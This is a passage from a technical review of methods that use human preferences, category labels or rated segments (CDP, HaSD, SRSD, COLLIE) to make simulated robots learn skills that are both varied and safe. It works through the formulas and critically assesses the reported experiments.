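Suppose the agent walks around a hazard in segment 1, which has a score of 2.0, and clips the hazard's edge in segment 2, which has a score of 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(0.5) is 1.65, so the predicted probability that the person prefers segment 1 is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 82%.

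Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks segment 1, the loss is 0.20 and the network changes little. If the person picks segment 2, the loss is 1.70 and the gradient with respect to the score difference is about four and a half times as large. A single choice doesn't show which of the 25 or 50 steps in a segment decided it. The network can learn this only from many pairs, as steps inside the hazard keep appearing in the rejected segments.

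Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a reward model trained this way has no natural zero that separates acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. If both segments are dangerous, the person can only pick the less dangerous one. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) also uses a variant that scores a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best possible ones, but this too only ranks one segment against another.

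Luan and colleagues extend their warning about networks trained on few labels to reward models, and add that people often can't tell two segments apart. This second problem is probably worse in skill discovery, because a good set of skills contains many behaviours that a person would find equally good, such as walking north and walking south. If the labeller must choose and slightly favours north, the reward model will learn that north is better, and the skills will become less varied for no good reason.

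### Good destinations, bad routes

Hussonnois and colleagues used a reward model in 2023 to decide where an agent should look for skills. Their method, Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP), rescales the learned scores to lie between 0 and 1 and defines the preferred region as all visited states with

r̂(s) ≥ β

where the user chooses the threshold β.

CDP uses an autoencoder to divide this region among the skills. This network compresses each state into one code from a fixed list, then reconstructs the state from that code. After training, each code z represents a cluster of similar states. The skill with that code receives the reward log q(s|z), where q(s|z) is the probability of state s under the network's reconstruction for z. The reward is highest near the centre of the cluster, so each skill is rewarded for reaching its own part of the preferred region.

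At first the agent has seen too little of its surroundings for anyone to know where that region is. CDP therefore repeats four steps:

1. A person compares pairs of segments, and the algorithm updates the reward model.
2. The algorithm recalculates the preferred region from the states it has stored.
3. The autoencoder divides the new region among the codes.
4. The agent explores, earning more for states that score well, that it has rarely visited, and that belong to its current code.

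The new experience then supplies segments for the next round of questions. As the agent spends more time in places that people seem to like, more of the questions concern those places. Hussonnois and colleagues expect this to reduce the number of labels needed.

The researchers first tested CDP in a two-dimensional room, with a simulated labeller that preferred positions near the top right corner. EDL, the unguided method on which CDP builds, spread its skills over the whole room, while CDP sent all of its skills to the corner. For this test, the researchers assumed that the agent had already seen the entire room, and they used the labeller's true reward instead of a learned one. The result shows, as expected, that restricting the region restricts the skills. In a more realistic test with a learned reward, CDP's exploration found more high-scoring states than the exploration method it extends,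 even when that method also used a learned preference reward.

On HalfCheetah, the simulated labeller preferred running backwards. CDP learned no relevant skills when its autoencoder received the robot's full state. Hussonnois and colleagues then gave the autoencoder the output of the reward model's last hidden layer, expecting that layer to keep the information that matters to the labeller. The robot learned to run backwards at various speeds, much as it did when the researchers selected velocity by hand. Klemsdal and colleagues had used a classifier's encoder in a similar way, but they needed expert recordings to train it.

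With a low threshold β, HalfCheetah's skills covered only short distances, which are easier to learn. With a high β, the robot went further, but its skills became more alike. Speeds varied most at the middle setting of 0.5.

Neither test contained a hazard. In 2025, Hussonnois and colleagues tried CDP in a room with four hazardous areas. It found varied and safe destinations, but some of its skills reached them by routes the labeller would have rejected. This can happen because the human judgements determine only the destinations. The final reward, log q(s|z), depends only on how well the current state matches the destination, so a skill that cuts through a hazard and arrives early receives more reward than one that goes around.

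### Human-Aligned Skill Discovery, step by step

Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD), from the same 2025 work by Hussonnois and colleagues, combines a reward model trained on human preferences with LSD's distance-maximising reward. It keeps the human score in the reward at every step of the route.

The policy learns from LSD's reward alone, with no labeller, for the first 30,000 steps in a simple two-dimensional room or 150,000 steps with simulated robots. An untrained policy only moves the agent around near its starting point, so a labeller would be choosing between two similar paths. After this first phase, the agent's behaviour is varied enough for the labeller's answers to be useful.

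The algorithm then collects preferences in ten sessions, spaced 12,000 steps apart in the two-dimensional room and 50,000 steps apart for the robots. In each session, it draws pairs of segments at random from the stored experience, using 128 pairs of 25-step segments in the room and 280 pairs of 50-step segments for the robots. After each session, it updates the reward model, an ensemble of three networks, with the Bradley–Terry loss.

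From the end of the first phase, the policy learns from the sum of two rewards:

r = α · r̂(s,a) + (φ(s') − φ(s))·z

The weight α sets how much human judgement counts relative to diversity. Hussonnois and colleagues used α = 0.2 in all their HaSD experiments. The policy, the latent space φ and the reward model keep changing together, so later questions are about skills that earlier answers have already influenced.

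The human term changes what the agent earns for crossing a hazard. In the earlier three-step example, walking through the hole earned 2.8 and the detour 2.6, because the intermediate states cancelled, but the scores r̂ don't cancel. If the reward model gives the step into the hole −2 and every other step 0, the straight path earns 2.8 − 2α and the detour still earns 2.6. The detour is better whenever α is above 0.1. With HaSD's setting of α = 0.2, the straight path earns 2.4.

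With the listed settings, however, the feedback sessions end early. Ten sessions that begin at step 30,000 end by about step 150,000 of a million-step run. In the robot runs, which last 5 or 10 million steps, the sessions end by about step 650,000. No labeller sees behaviour that first appears after that, so its score depends on how well the reward model generalises. The main argument for online feedback is that people can react to dangers nobody foresaw, but in these experiments that applies only to dangers the agent meets in roughly the first sixth of training. The algorithm allows later sessions, and a user concerned about unexpected behaviour that appears late would want to save some labels for them.

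### Choosing the balance after training

The right α is hard to know in advance. Testing several values by training a new agent for each requires separate human feedback for every run. The choice can matter a lot. When Lin and Brown added a preference-trained reward to a task reward, the results were highly sensitive to the weight between them. Users may also disagree about how much diversity they would give up for safety.

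α-HaSD handles this by making α an input to the policy, which becomes π(a|s,z,α). At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a code z as usual and also draws α from the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The network receives α along with the state, and the reward for that episode uses the same α. The policy can therefore learn a separate balance for each value while relying on a single reward model and one set of labels. After training, the user sets α directly, with no further training or feedback.

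In the two-dimensional room, Hussonnois and colleagues found that α-HaSD's skills resembled those of unguided LSD at α = 0, and became safer but covered less ground as α rose. The policy behaved sensibly at values between those used in training, such as 0.4. It failed at values outside the training range, so users can't get extra safety by raising α to 5.

Users who can set α freely can switch off the human guidance by setting it to 0. Because 0 is one of the five values used in training, the agent spends about a fifth of its episodes practising skills without that guidance. Hussonnois and colleagues found that negative values can produce skills that go against human preferences, and they recommend that applications always keep α positive. If the purpose is safety, the developer should probably set a higher minimum than that.

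### What the skills looked like

The two-dimensional room in the HaSD experiments is circular, with walls and four fixed hazards. The agent starts in the centre, observes only its own coordinates, and moves for 75 steps, choosing the direction and length of each. The stated preference is to travel as far as possible from the start while avoiding the hazards. A simulated labeller applies it by giving each step a score:

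distance from the start + length of the last move − 1 if inside a hazard

This rule is less strict about hazards than the sentence it stands for. Suppose two 25-step segments differ only in that one is 0.2 units further from the centre at every step and spends three steps in a hazard. The extra distance adds 5 points and the hazard subtracts 3, so the labeller prefers the segment that enters the hazard. If HaSD's skills occasionally enter a hazard briefly in this room, the cause may be the labeller's rule as much as the learning algorithm.

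Hussonnois and colleagues sampled 2,000 skills from each method's trained policies and plotted their paths. Unlike LSD's paths, HaSD's went around the hazards while still covering the safe areas well. The researchers also tested SMERL, a method that first learns to earn a reward and then looks for different ways of earning it. SMERL avoided the hazards slightly better than HaSD, but its paths covered much less of the room. This held whether SMERL was given the labeller's true reward or had to learn one from preferences. At least in this room, learning diverse skills and then correcting them seems to preserve more variety than learning good behaviour and then varying it.

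HaSD could also learn preferences unrelated to hazards. When the simulated labeller preferred paths to the north-east, the skills spread over only that part of the room. When it preferred L-shaped paths, the skills turned corners only after the researchers added the last three positions to the state. The reward model scores one step at a time, and a single position contains no information about the shape of a path. The same limit applies to safety. A person may object to a robot that circles someone for a minute, but a reward model that receives only the robot's current position can't represent that objection.

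The harder tests used five simulated robots from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, listed here in order of difficulty: Point, Car, Racecar, the four-legged Doggo and Ant. In the first environment, a square room, each robot started in the centre among four hazards and moved for 200 steps. The robots could pass through the walls. The labeller's rule was much stricter here, subtracting 100 points for a step in a hazard and 10 for passing through a wall.

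With Point and Racecar, the results resembled those in the two-dimensional room. LSD's skills covered a lot of ground but took little account of the labeller's preferences, while HaSD balanced coverage and preferences better. With Car, Doggo and Ant, LSD failed to learn relevant skills. Its few movements covered little ground, so they posed little safety risk. HaSD uses LSD's reward to drive exploration, and because that reward was ineffective here, HaSD's skills depended mostly on the human term.

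This failure limits what human feedback can do, because a reward model can only steer an agent between behaviours that it already produces. LSD had worked well on the MuJoCo Ant, so the failure isn't a general weakness of LSD on four-legged robots. The state in Safety Gymnasium includes lidar readings of the distance to nearby hazards, and Hussonnois and colleagues found that these readings disrupted LSD, so they hid them from φ. The readings probably disrupted LSD because it rewards any large change in the numbers describing a state, and a robot can change its lidar readings by turning on the spot. LSD still failed on the three robots with the readings hidden, so a different diversity objective might work better there.

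The second environment had a box in the middle of the room, and the labeller preferred segments in which the robot pushed the box far from where it started. With all five robots, including the three that had struggled among the hazards, HaSD moved the box over more of the room than LSD did. The labeller's choices rewarded moving the box, which LSD's objective does not specifically do. This is good evidence that preferences can direct a robot towards something useful, but it isn't evidence about safety.

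### Naming the behaviour instead of comparing it

Preference feedback ranks behaviours on a single scale from worse to better, which suits a labeller who wants only one kind of behaviour. But a football-playing robot has to run, turn and kick, and none of these is better than the others. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) argue in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* that preference methods tend to settle on one kind of behaviour, so a robot might learn many ways of running forward and never kick the ball.

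Their alternative, Semantically Relevant Skill Discovery (SRSD), shows the labeller one segment at a time. The labeller marks the segment "irrelevant" if it contains no behaviour of interest, and otherwise names its category, such as running or kicking. The researchers support this approach with work in cognitive psychology on how readily people sort what they see into everyday categories.

A network called the semantic predictor learns from these labels. It gives every step a score q(c|s,a) for each category c, with "irrelevant" as one of the categories, and adds up the scores over the segment. The probability of category c is then

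p(c|segment) = exp(Σ q(c|s,a)) / Σ_k exp(Σ q(k|s,a))

where k runs over all the categories. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with several categories competing to describe one segment, in place of two segments competing for one person's choice.

SRSD also reserves part of the code z for the category. In the experiments with simulated robots, z had 32 entries. Four of them specified which of the four relevant categories was chosen, with a 1 for that category and 0 for the others, and the remaining 28 took random values. This lets an agent learn many ways of running under one category setting and many ways of jumping under another. Without this division, the agent could end up learning only skills from whichever category is easiest.

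The relevance reward for a single step is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gives to the category in z. If z specifies running and the predictor gives running a probability of 0.8, the reward is −0.22. If the robot rolls over and the probability drops to 0.05, the reward is −3.0. This is close to DIAYN's reward, but DIAYN's codes get their meaning only from training, whereas in SRSD people decide what part of the code means.

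The full reward has three terms:

r = r_explore + r_diverse + w · r_relevant

The exploration term is higher for movements unlike those the agent has already made, and the diversity term is higher when a movement fits the whole code z. The weight w is the share of the label budget already used. It starts at zero, so the agent explores freely at first, as in HaSD. With 140 labels per session and a budget of 1,400, w rises by 0.1 after each session until it reaches 1.

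Interesting behaviour can be rare in the stored experience. When the algorithm picked segments at random, only 15% of the labels for Quadruped and 2% of those for Hopper, a one-legged robot, fell into a relevant category. SRSD therefore first has the predictor sort a large batch of segments, then discards those that look irrelevant and takes roughly equal numbers from the other categories. With this filter, more than half of the labels for every robot were relevant.

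Hussonnois and colleagues tested the skills on four robots, Walker, Quadruped, Cheetah and Hopper, each with several downstream tasks. They tried randomly chosen skills, the best of a sample, and skills trained for another 96,000 steps on the task's reward. They then estimated the chance that SRSD would score higher than another method on a randomly chosen task, where 0.5 means no difference. The average was above 0.5 against every other method, and the advantage was statistically significant except against HaSD before the extra training.

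Comparing SRSD with HaSD is more informative than comparing it with methods without human feedback, because only SRSD and HaSD had information about the test in advance. The relevant categories were the downstream tasks themselves, and the simulated labeller used those tasks' rewards to assign its labels. SRSD clearly outperformed HaSD only after both had trained further on the task.

A test in a circular room gives better evidence for categories. The researchers marked 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors as relevant and checked whether the skills reached them. HaSD, which they had extended to handle several preferences, got noticeably worse from four sectors on, while SRSD kept covering the sectors evenly. The researchers also prove that comparisons become less informative as the number of categories grows.

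In a small trial, members of the research team labelled 400 segments in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills closely resembled those learned from simulated feedback, although the team and the simulator disagreed on 30% of the labels, partly because people often accepted paths that ended just outside the target sector. That tolerance does little harm at the edge of a sector, but it would matter if the boundary marked a hazard such as a stairwell.

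SRSD is designed to learn relevant skills, and any safety is a by-product. Its experiments contained no hazards and measured no safety costs. Cheetah and Hopper both learned backflips, which Hussonnois and colleagues present as examples of diverse skills, although a flip would count as a failure in the Not-Flip task. A labeller could mark dangerous behaviour "irrelevant", and the agent would then receive less reward for it. But a robot that falls on someone would get the same label as one that stands still, so the reward could not penalise one more than the other.

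## Labelling a few states and spreading the labels to their neighbours

Training a network to turn human answers into a reward takes many answers. HaSD used 2,800 comparisons from a simulated labeller in each robot run, and Hussonnois and colleagues allowed SRSD up to 1,400 labels. Luan and colleagues used 40 labels for most tasks with COLLIE, and trained no extra network on them.

COLLIE is meant to reduce overfitting to a small set of labels. Many functions fit the same 40 judgements but differ on other states, and which one a network learns depends partly on chance during training. A run on Ant also produces 16 million unlabelled states, which hold a lot of information about which states belong together. Two states that are one time step apart usually deserve the same judgement. METRA already uses such steps to build its latent space φ, so COLLIE can extend each label to nearby states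 in φ without training anything new.

Small sets of labels don't always cause overfitting. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) addresses the related problem of selecting safe behaviour from recorded data for a policy to imitate. Its scoring network normally learned from 200 labelled trajectories of a thousand states each. When the training data was cut a hundredfold, to about 2,000 states, the unsafe share of the data the network kept rose only from 29% to 35%, and imitation produced a safe policy on 10 of 15 tasks instead of 11. The paper explains this by saying that a few features of the state are enough to separate safe from unsafe in these environments. That is also true of most of COLLIE's tasks, where the rule is a wedge or a circle in x and y. But the 2,000 states came from 200 trajectories, so they were probably more varied than COLLIE's 40 short segments.

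### From a rating to a weight

COLLIE adds labelling sessions to METRA's training loop. On Ant, the agent practises without any labels for the first 2,000 of 10,000 rounds. Every 1,000 rounds after that, the algorithm picks five segments of 20 consecutive states from the stored experience for labelling, favouring segments unlike those already labelled. Labelling stops once the budget of 40 is used up.

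A labeller rates each segment 0 for bad, 1 for neutral or 2 for good. Two dangerous segments can both get a 0, whereas someone comparing them would have to call one of them better. In nearly all the experiments the labeller is a program, which rates a segment bad if any of its states is bad, good if all are good, and neutral otherwise. Most tasks use only the bad and neutral ratings.

Every state in a segment inherits the segment's rating, so 40 ratings produce 800 labelled states, or one in 20,000 of the states the agent visits. Some of these labels are wrong. If the robot steps into a hazard on the last of the 20 steps, the 19 safe states before it are also labelled bad. These errors don't seem to matter much. Luan and colleagues also tried segments of 40 and 60 states, which should contain more of them, and safe state coverage on Ant North hardly changed (1,333.2 with 20 states, 1,325.2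 with 40 and 1,327.6 with 60). But the longer segments also supplied two and three times as many labelled states, which may have made up for the errors.

To judge a new state s, the algorithm finds the nearest labelled state of each class in the latent space. Call the distances d₀ for bad, d₁ for neutral and d₂ for good. The guidance signal is

w(s) = (0·e^(−d₀) + 1·e^(−d₁) + 2·e^(−d₂)) / (e^(−d₀) + e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

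This takes a softmax of the negative distances to get three weights that add up to one, then uses those weights to average the ratings 0, 1 and 2. For example, a state might be at distance 0.5 from the nearest bad label, 2 from the nearest neutral one and 4 from the nearest good one.

| Class | Rating | Distance | e^(−distance) | Share | Rating × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.798 | 0 |
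| Neutral | 1 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Good | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The last column adds up to a weight w of about 0.23, so a step from this state earns less than a quarter of the reward it would earn under METRA. Swapping the bad and good distances raises w to about 1.77, so the step earns more than it would under METRA. A state equally far from all three classes has a weight of exactly 1.

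Only the differences between the distances affect w. A state with distances of 100.5, 102 and 104 also has a weight of 0.23, although its nearest label is about a hundred units away. The weight therefore does not measure how unfamiliar a state is, and an agent that reaches an unfamiliar state gets a confident weight there even if no label is relevant to it. This is a good reason to label segments unlike those already labelled.

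When a task has only bad and neutral labels, the good class drops out and the formula becomes

w(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(d₁ − d₀))

w is 0.95 when the nearest neutral label is three units closer than the nearest bad one, and 0.05 when it is three units further away. Three units is a short distance in a latent space where each step can cover one unit and an episode lasts 200 steps. Away from the boundaries, w is therefore mostly close to 1 where the nearest label is neutral and close to 0 where it is bad.

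The labels belong to states, not to points in the latent space, so old labels stay usable without retraining. As φ changes during training, the latent positions of the labelled states change with it, and the algorithm recomputes the distances. Computing a few hundred distances per state takes little compute.

### When close states deserve different labels

All of this depends on neighbours in φ deserving the same rating. Luan and colleagues call a latent space with this property semantically coherent. If g(s) is the rating a person would give to state s, then for every ε > 0 there must be some δ > 0 such that

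‖φ(s₁) − φ(s₂)‖ ≤ δ implies P[g(s₁) = g(s₂)] ≥ 1 − ε

Nobody can train φ on this condition directly, because that would require a rating for every state. Luan and colleagues instead use METRA's limit, which keeps consecutive states within one unit of each other under φ, and argue that consecutive states should usually have the same rating.

But the limit only ensures that states close in time are close in φ, while the definition requires states close in φ to be alike. A useless φ that sends every state to the same point would satisfy the limit. METRA's reward pulls unlike states apart by stretching φ wherever skills can travel far. A φ trained this way should separate places that are many steps apart, but nothing forces it to separate a safe posture from a dangerous one if the robot can switch between them quickly.

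This could go wrong in HalfCheetah. Suppose φ has one coordinate for position along the track and another for posture, and a flip takes ten steps, so an upright robot and a flipped one at the same position are at most ten units apart. The robot is standing upright at position 50. The nearest neutral label is an upright state at position 30, which is 20 units away, and the nearest bad label is a flipped state at position 48, which is about 10.2 units away. This makes w practically zero even though nothing is wrong with the robot. More labels along the track would fix this, but the method is meant to need only a few.

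Hazards that are easy to enter and hard to leave are a worse case. METRA's latent space puts the foot of a ledge at most one unit from the edge above it. If the edge is labelled neutral and the foot bad, then at the edge d₁ is 0 and d₀ is at most 1, so w can't exceed 0.73. At the foot, w can't fall below 0.27. So w differs less between the top and bottom of a fall the robot may never recover from than between the two sides of a large painted circle. COLLIE's experiments don't test this case, because their hazard areas are marked regions that a robot can walk into and out of.

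### Moving the weight into the reward

COLLIE's weight begins as a change to METRA's limit. For consecutive states s and s',

‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ w(s)

A step from a state with w = 0.2 can cover at most 0.2 units, so skills gain little by travelling through such states. With w in the limit, φ would have to adapt to each new batch of labels before the labels affected the policy, which Luan and colleagues say makes training unstable. They therefore move w into the reward, as Kim, Lee and colleagues did with DoDont's classifier.

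The move is a change of variable. Define a rescaled latent function ψ(s) = φ(s)/w(s), which is possible because w is always above zero. Dividing both sides of the limit by w(s) gives

‖φ(s')/w(s) − ψ(s)‖ ≤ 1

The first term would be ψ(s') if its denominator were w(s'). Luan and colleagues assume that w(s) ≈ w(s'), since the two states are only one step apart, and the limit becomes METRA's own:

‖ψ(s') − ψ(s)‖ ≤ 1

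The same assumption simplifies the reward:

(φ(s') − φ(s))·z = (w(s')ψ(s') − w(s)ψ(s))·z ≈ w(s)·(ψ(s') − ψ(s))·z

Since ψ is just another learned function, it can take over the name φ. The reward is then METRA's reward multiplied by the weight:

r(s, z, s') = w(s)·(φ(s') − φ(s))·z

The derivation is a little cleaner than DoDont's, because w depends on one state and the classifier's output depends on two. Luan and colleagues call the new objective nearly equivalent to the old one. That is fair in the middle of a safe or unsafe area, where w barely changes, but not at the border. The approximation to the reward leaves out the term

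(w(s') − w(s))·ψ(s')·z

A single step can change d₀ and d₁ by one unit each, which is enough to lower w from 0.73 to 0.27. If the robot is 20 units out in the direction of z when this happens, the missing term is about −9.2, while the remaining term is at most 0.73.

The approximate version is better for avoiding hazards, because putting w in the reward makes the total depend on the route. With w in the limit, the intermediate states still cancel, as they do in METRA. In the three-step METRA example, the straight path through the hole earned 2.8 and the detour 2.6. If w is 0.1 in the hole and 1 elsewhere, the straight path now earns 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 1.99, and the detour still earns 2.6. COLLIE weights each step only by the state it leaves, so the step into the hole still earns its full reward and the step out earns a tenth of it. DoDont's weights cut the straight path further, to 1.18,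 because they applied to both steps.

The change only partly decouples w from the learning of φ, although Luan and colleagues also describe it as a decoupling. The limit on φ no longer contains w, but φ is still trained to increase w(s)·(φ(s') − φ(s))·z. Where w is low, this objective does less to spread states apart. The labels therefore shape the latent space, which in turn determines how far each label spreads.

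The weight in the weighted reward doesn't have to come from labels. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) multiplied METRA's reward by a score from a large pretrained model. They gave ChatGPT or Claude a description of the robot's state and asked for a function that returns 1 for desirable states and 0 for the rest. For HalfCheetah, the function compared the angle of the robot's front tip with a threshold of 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees. For robots with cameras, a model that matches images to text compared each frame with phrases such as "agent flips over" and "agent stands normally". Their method, FoG, needed no ratings of the robot's behaviour. If someone can describe the hazard in a sentence, even 40 labels may be more human effort than necessary. Labels are more useful for behaviour that people recognise but can't easily describe.

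### How COLLIE scored

Luan and colleagues compared COLLIE with the three unguided methods (DIAYN, LSD and METRA) and with their own versions of DoDont and the encoder method by Klemsdal, Herland and Murad. They also ran an oracle, which is COLLIE with a weight w(s) designed by hand from the task's true rule. The table gives safe state coverage, with the standard deviation over five training runs and the safe state ratio in brackets.

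| Task | METRA | DoDont (rebuilt) | COLLIE | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant North | −1,425.8 ± 756.1 (20.4%) | 1,307.2 ± 188.3 (93.4%) | 1,333.2 ± 129.1 (96.9%) | 1,381.4 ± 150.1 (92.6%) |
| Ant Range | −1,247.4 ± 148.0 (23.9%) | −427.6 ± 224.1 (36.7%) | 362.2 ± 94.6 (80.9%) | 620.8 ± 35.5 (94.3%) |
| HalfCheetah Right | −8.4 ± 4.2 (48.0%) | 82.8 ± 9.6 (86.7%) | 102.2 ± 4.3 (98.7%) | 97.8 ± 4.9 (99.0%) |
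| Quadruped North | −200.8 ± 77.7 (21.1%) | 115.2 ± 41.6 (76.0%) | 128.4 ± 44.6 (87.6%) | 112.6 ± 18.1 (79.8%) |
| Humanoid Hole | 21.6 ± 10.8 (82.3%) | 75.8 ± 14.5 (84.2%) | 80.6 ± 25.0 (90.5%) | 75.2 ± 9.4 (91.2%) |

On Ant North, COLLIE's scores imply that it visited about 1,420 cells, roughly 1,380 of them safe, compared with about 490 safe cells for unguided METRA. COLLIE therefore not only removed unsafe skills but also shifted practice from the east, south and west to the northern wedge, where it covered nearly three times as much ground as METRA.

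Ant Range was harder. The permitted area is a circle of radius 20, which contains about 1,260 cells. COLLIE reached about 470 of them and entered about 110 outside the circle, while the oracle reached about 660 and entered about 40 outside. Since the two differ only in where w comes from, most of that gap must be due to the labels and how the method spreads them. The oracle still covered only about half the circle, so METRA's exploration misses cells even when the weights are right.

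COLLIE's average was higher than the oracle's on HalfCheetah Right, Quadruped North and Humanoid Hole, although Luan and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper limit on performance. These leads are small compared with the variation between runs, so the labels appear to have done about as well as the hand-designed weight on every task in the table except Ant Range.

The Quadruped and Humanoid robots receive only 64-by-64-pixel images as input, and Luan and colleagues allowed them 100 labels. But the listed settings, five labels every 1,000 rounds in a run of 5,000 rounds, give at most 25, so either the real settings were different for these robots or COLLIE used fewer labels than stated. The floor is coloured so that the robot can work out its position from the image, and both tasks are about position. The results are good evidence that label spreading works from images when the latent space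 only has to encode position, but they don't test whether it can identify a bad posture.

The one posture task, HalfCheetah Not-Flip, uses the robot's physical state. COLLIE had a coverage of 215.6 ± 3.1, the oracle 209.6 ± 14.0 and METRA 187.2 ± 10.6. COLLIE did better than one would expect given the worry about crowded postures. But METRA, with no information about flipping, already had a safe state ratio of 89.2%, so there was little left to improve. METRA's figures imply about 213 safe strips of track and 26 unsafe ones, and removing the unsafe ones would roughly match COLLIE's score.

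The 89.2% ratio makes unguided METRA look much safer than it probably is. In the HalfCheetah experiment by Yang and colleagues, METRA rolled over about half the time. Yang's and Luan's groups trained their agents separately, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in measures probably explains much of the gap. Luan's group counts strips of track, so a robot can spend half its time on its back and add few strips to the unsafe count. Measuring the time spent flipped would be a much better test of COLLIE here.

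In Safety Gym Hazard, a simulated car has to keep out of hazard areas whose positions change between runs. Even the oracle, which uses the true weights, had a coverage of −20.8 and a safe state ratio of 37.0%, against 28.3% for both METRA and DIAYN. The oracle's scores imply about 80 visited cells, each 0.01 units on a side, so the skills covered very little ground. Hussonnois and colleagues had a similar failure with LSD on a car robot in the successor to this benchmark. When the true weights can't produce safe skills, the problem lies in the skill discovery or the weighting, and we learn little from comparing ways of obtaining the weights.

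Luan and colleagues also tested the "good" rating, which raises w above 1, so the same formula can attract the agent as well as discourage it. They used two Ant tasks that combined a forbidden area with a preferred northern wedge, and scored the results with two extended versions of safe state coverage, one of which counts good cells twice. COLLIE beat almost all the baselines, and its paths densely filled the preferred area.

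### The rebuilt baselines

The comparison with DoDont matters most for the overfitting argument, because DoDont uses a classifier, the kind of extra network COLLIE avoids. On three of the five tasks in the table, the two methods are too close to tell apart. COLLIE leads by 26 points on Ant North, with standard deviations of 129 and 188, and its leads on Quadruped North and Humanoid Hole are also well within the noise. COLLIE is clearly better on HalfCheetah Right and far better on Ant Range. On Ant Hole, the two methods' scores are again close.

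Luan and colleagues blame the instability of a network trained on few labels, but a classifier that overfits badly should do poorly on every task, so this doesn't fully explain the result on Ant Range. The unit of labelling may matter just as much. The original DoDont gives one label to a whole recording. If the rebuilt version did the same, nearly every recording on Ant Range would be labelled bad, because METRA's skills usually leave the circle before the episode ends. The safe early part of each recording would be labelled bad too, leaving the classifier few examples of good behaviour near the start. COLLIE's 20-step segments avoid this, since many of them lie entirely inside the circle. On Ant North, whole-recording labels mislabel much less safe behaviour, because a robot that heads south or east leaves the wedge almost immediately.

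The rebuilt DoDont also differs from the published method in its data. Luan and colleagues deliberately used no expert videos. Instead, every 1,000 rounds (1,500 for the robots with cameras), they drew two trajectories from the agent's own experience and updated the classifier, until the dataset was about as large as the original. The "do" examples therefore came from acceptable behaviour by an untrained or half-trained robot. This is a reasonable way to test DoDont when nobody has recordings, which is the situation COLLIE is for, but it doesn't show how DoDont performs with good recordings.

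Yang and colleagues did run DoDont with expert recordings. On a quadruped with a camera, it avoided a hazardous area. On the two-legged Cheetah, it failed to avoid one, because the classifier's output was uncertain for the robot's starting states and the low weights there discouraged exploration. In a separate test of flipping, DoDont flipped in more than 35% of episodes and METRA in more than 70%. Yang and colleagues traced this to the classifier relying on the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture. Kim, Lee and colleagues had expected that shortcut, so in their own posture experiments they gave the policy physical states and showed the classifier videos with a plain floor. A trained classifier can evidently go wrong even with good recordings, but for different reasons from the one Luan and colleagues give.

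Luan and colleagues made a larger change to Klemsdal and colleagues' method, moving it from DIAYN to METRA so that DIAYN's static skills would not handicap the guidance in the comparison. They also gave it the same kind of data as the rebuilt DoDont. Its coverage was −429.2 on Ant North and −539.2 on Ant Range, better than unguided METRA but still far below zero. On HalfCheetah Right, 52.7% of the track its skills visited was on the permitted side, little more than METRA's 48.0%. The skills spread in both directions, as they had in Klemsdal and colleagues' own HalfCheetah experiment.

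The experiments leave out the most direct test of the overfitting claim, which would be to train a small classifier on the same 800 labelled states as COLLIE, with the same choice of segments. They also include no baseline that learns from preferences, although Luan and colleagues warn that reward models overfit too. The results show that spreading labels through φ works with very few labels, but not how much worse a classifier would do if given the same labelled segments.

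### Smoothing, and a different latent space

Luan and colleagues also tested several parts of COLLIE by changing or removing them. One is a smoothing rule, which is supposed to keep w from jumping when new labels arrive. In round e of a run with T rounds, the algorithm uses

w_e(s) = (1 − β)·w(s) + β, with β = max(0, 1 − k·e/T)

At the start β is 1, so every state has a weight of 1 and the agent explores as METRA would. β then falls to zero at a rate set by k, and the labels gradually come to determine the weights. An infinite k means no smoothing.

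| k | Smoothing ends at round | Ant North | Ant Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,333 | 1,349.0 ± 162.0 | 312.4 ± 59.8 |
| 5 (default) | 2,000 | 1,333.2 ± 129.1 | 362.2 ± 94.6 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,251.8 ± 99.4 | 399.4 ± 65.1 |
| Infinite | none | 1,120.8 ± 420.0 | 320.0 ± 91.1 |

Luan and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes training more stable, but their listed settings make this hard to believe. The first labels arrive after 2,000 rounds, and smoothing ends at round 2,000 with k = 5 and at round 1,000 with k = 10. Unless the code gives states some weight other than 1 before there are any labels, the last three rows of the table describe the same algorithm and differ only by chance. The results are consistent with this. The low score without smoothing on Ant North has a standard deviation of 420, which suggests one or two bad runs out of five, and k = 10 scores best on Ant Range. Only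 k = 3 smooths anything after the labels arrive, and it does no better than the default. A gradual start may still be a good idea, but this experiment barely tests it.

In another test, Luan and colleagues replaced METRA's temporal limit with LSD's Euclidean one. Coverage fell from 1,333.2 to 657.6 ± 432.5 on Ant North and from 215.6 to 104.2 ± 21.5 on HalfCheetah Not-Flip. They take this as evidence that a semantically coherent latent space is important for spreading labels.

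In COLLIE, φ determines how far each label reaches and also supplies the reward for travelling, so the new limit on φ changes how the skills explore even before anyone labels anything. The unguided methods, which use no labels, show how large this effect on exploration can be. On Not-Flip, METRA had a coverage of 187.2 and LSD 71.2, a gap of 116 points. The gap between COLLIE and its Euclidean version is 111 points, so weaker exploration could account for all of it.

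An experiment could isolate the effect of label spreading by keeping METRA's φ for the reward and measuring only the distances to the labels in raw state space. Any drop in scores would then have to come from poorer spreading. Luan and colleagues don't report this experiment, but their code is public, so another group could run it. They published COLLIE at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, and no independent replication or successor seems to have appeared as of early October.

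## How safety enters the objective and what it costs in diversity

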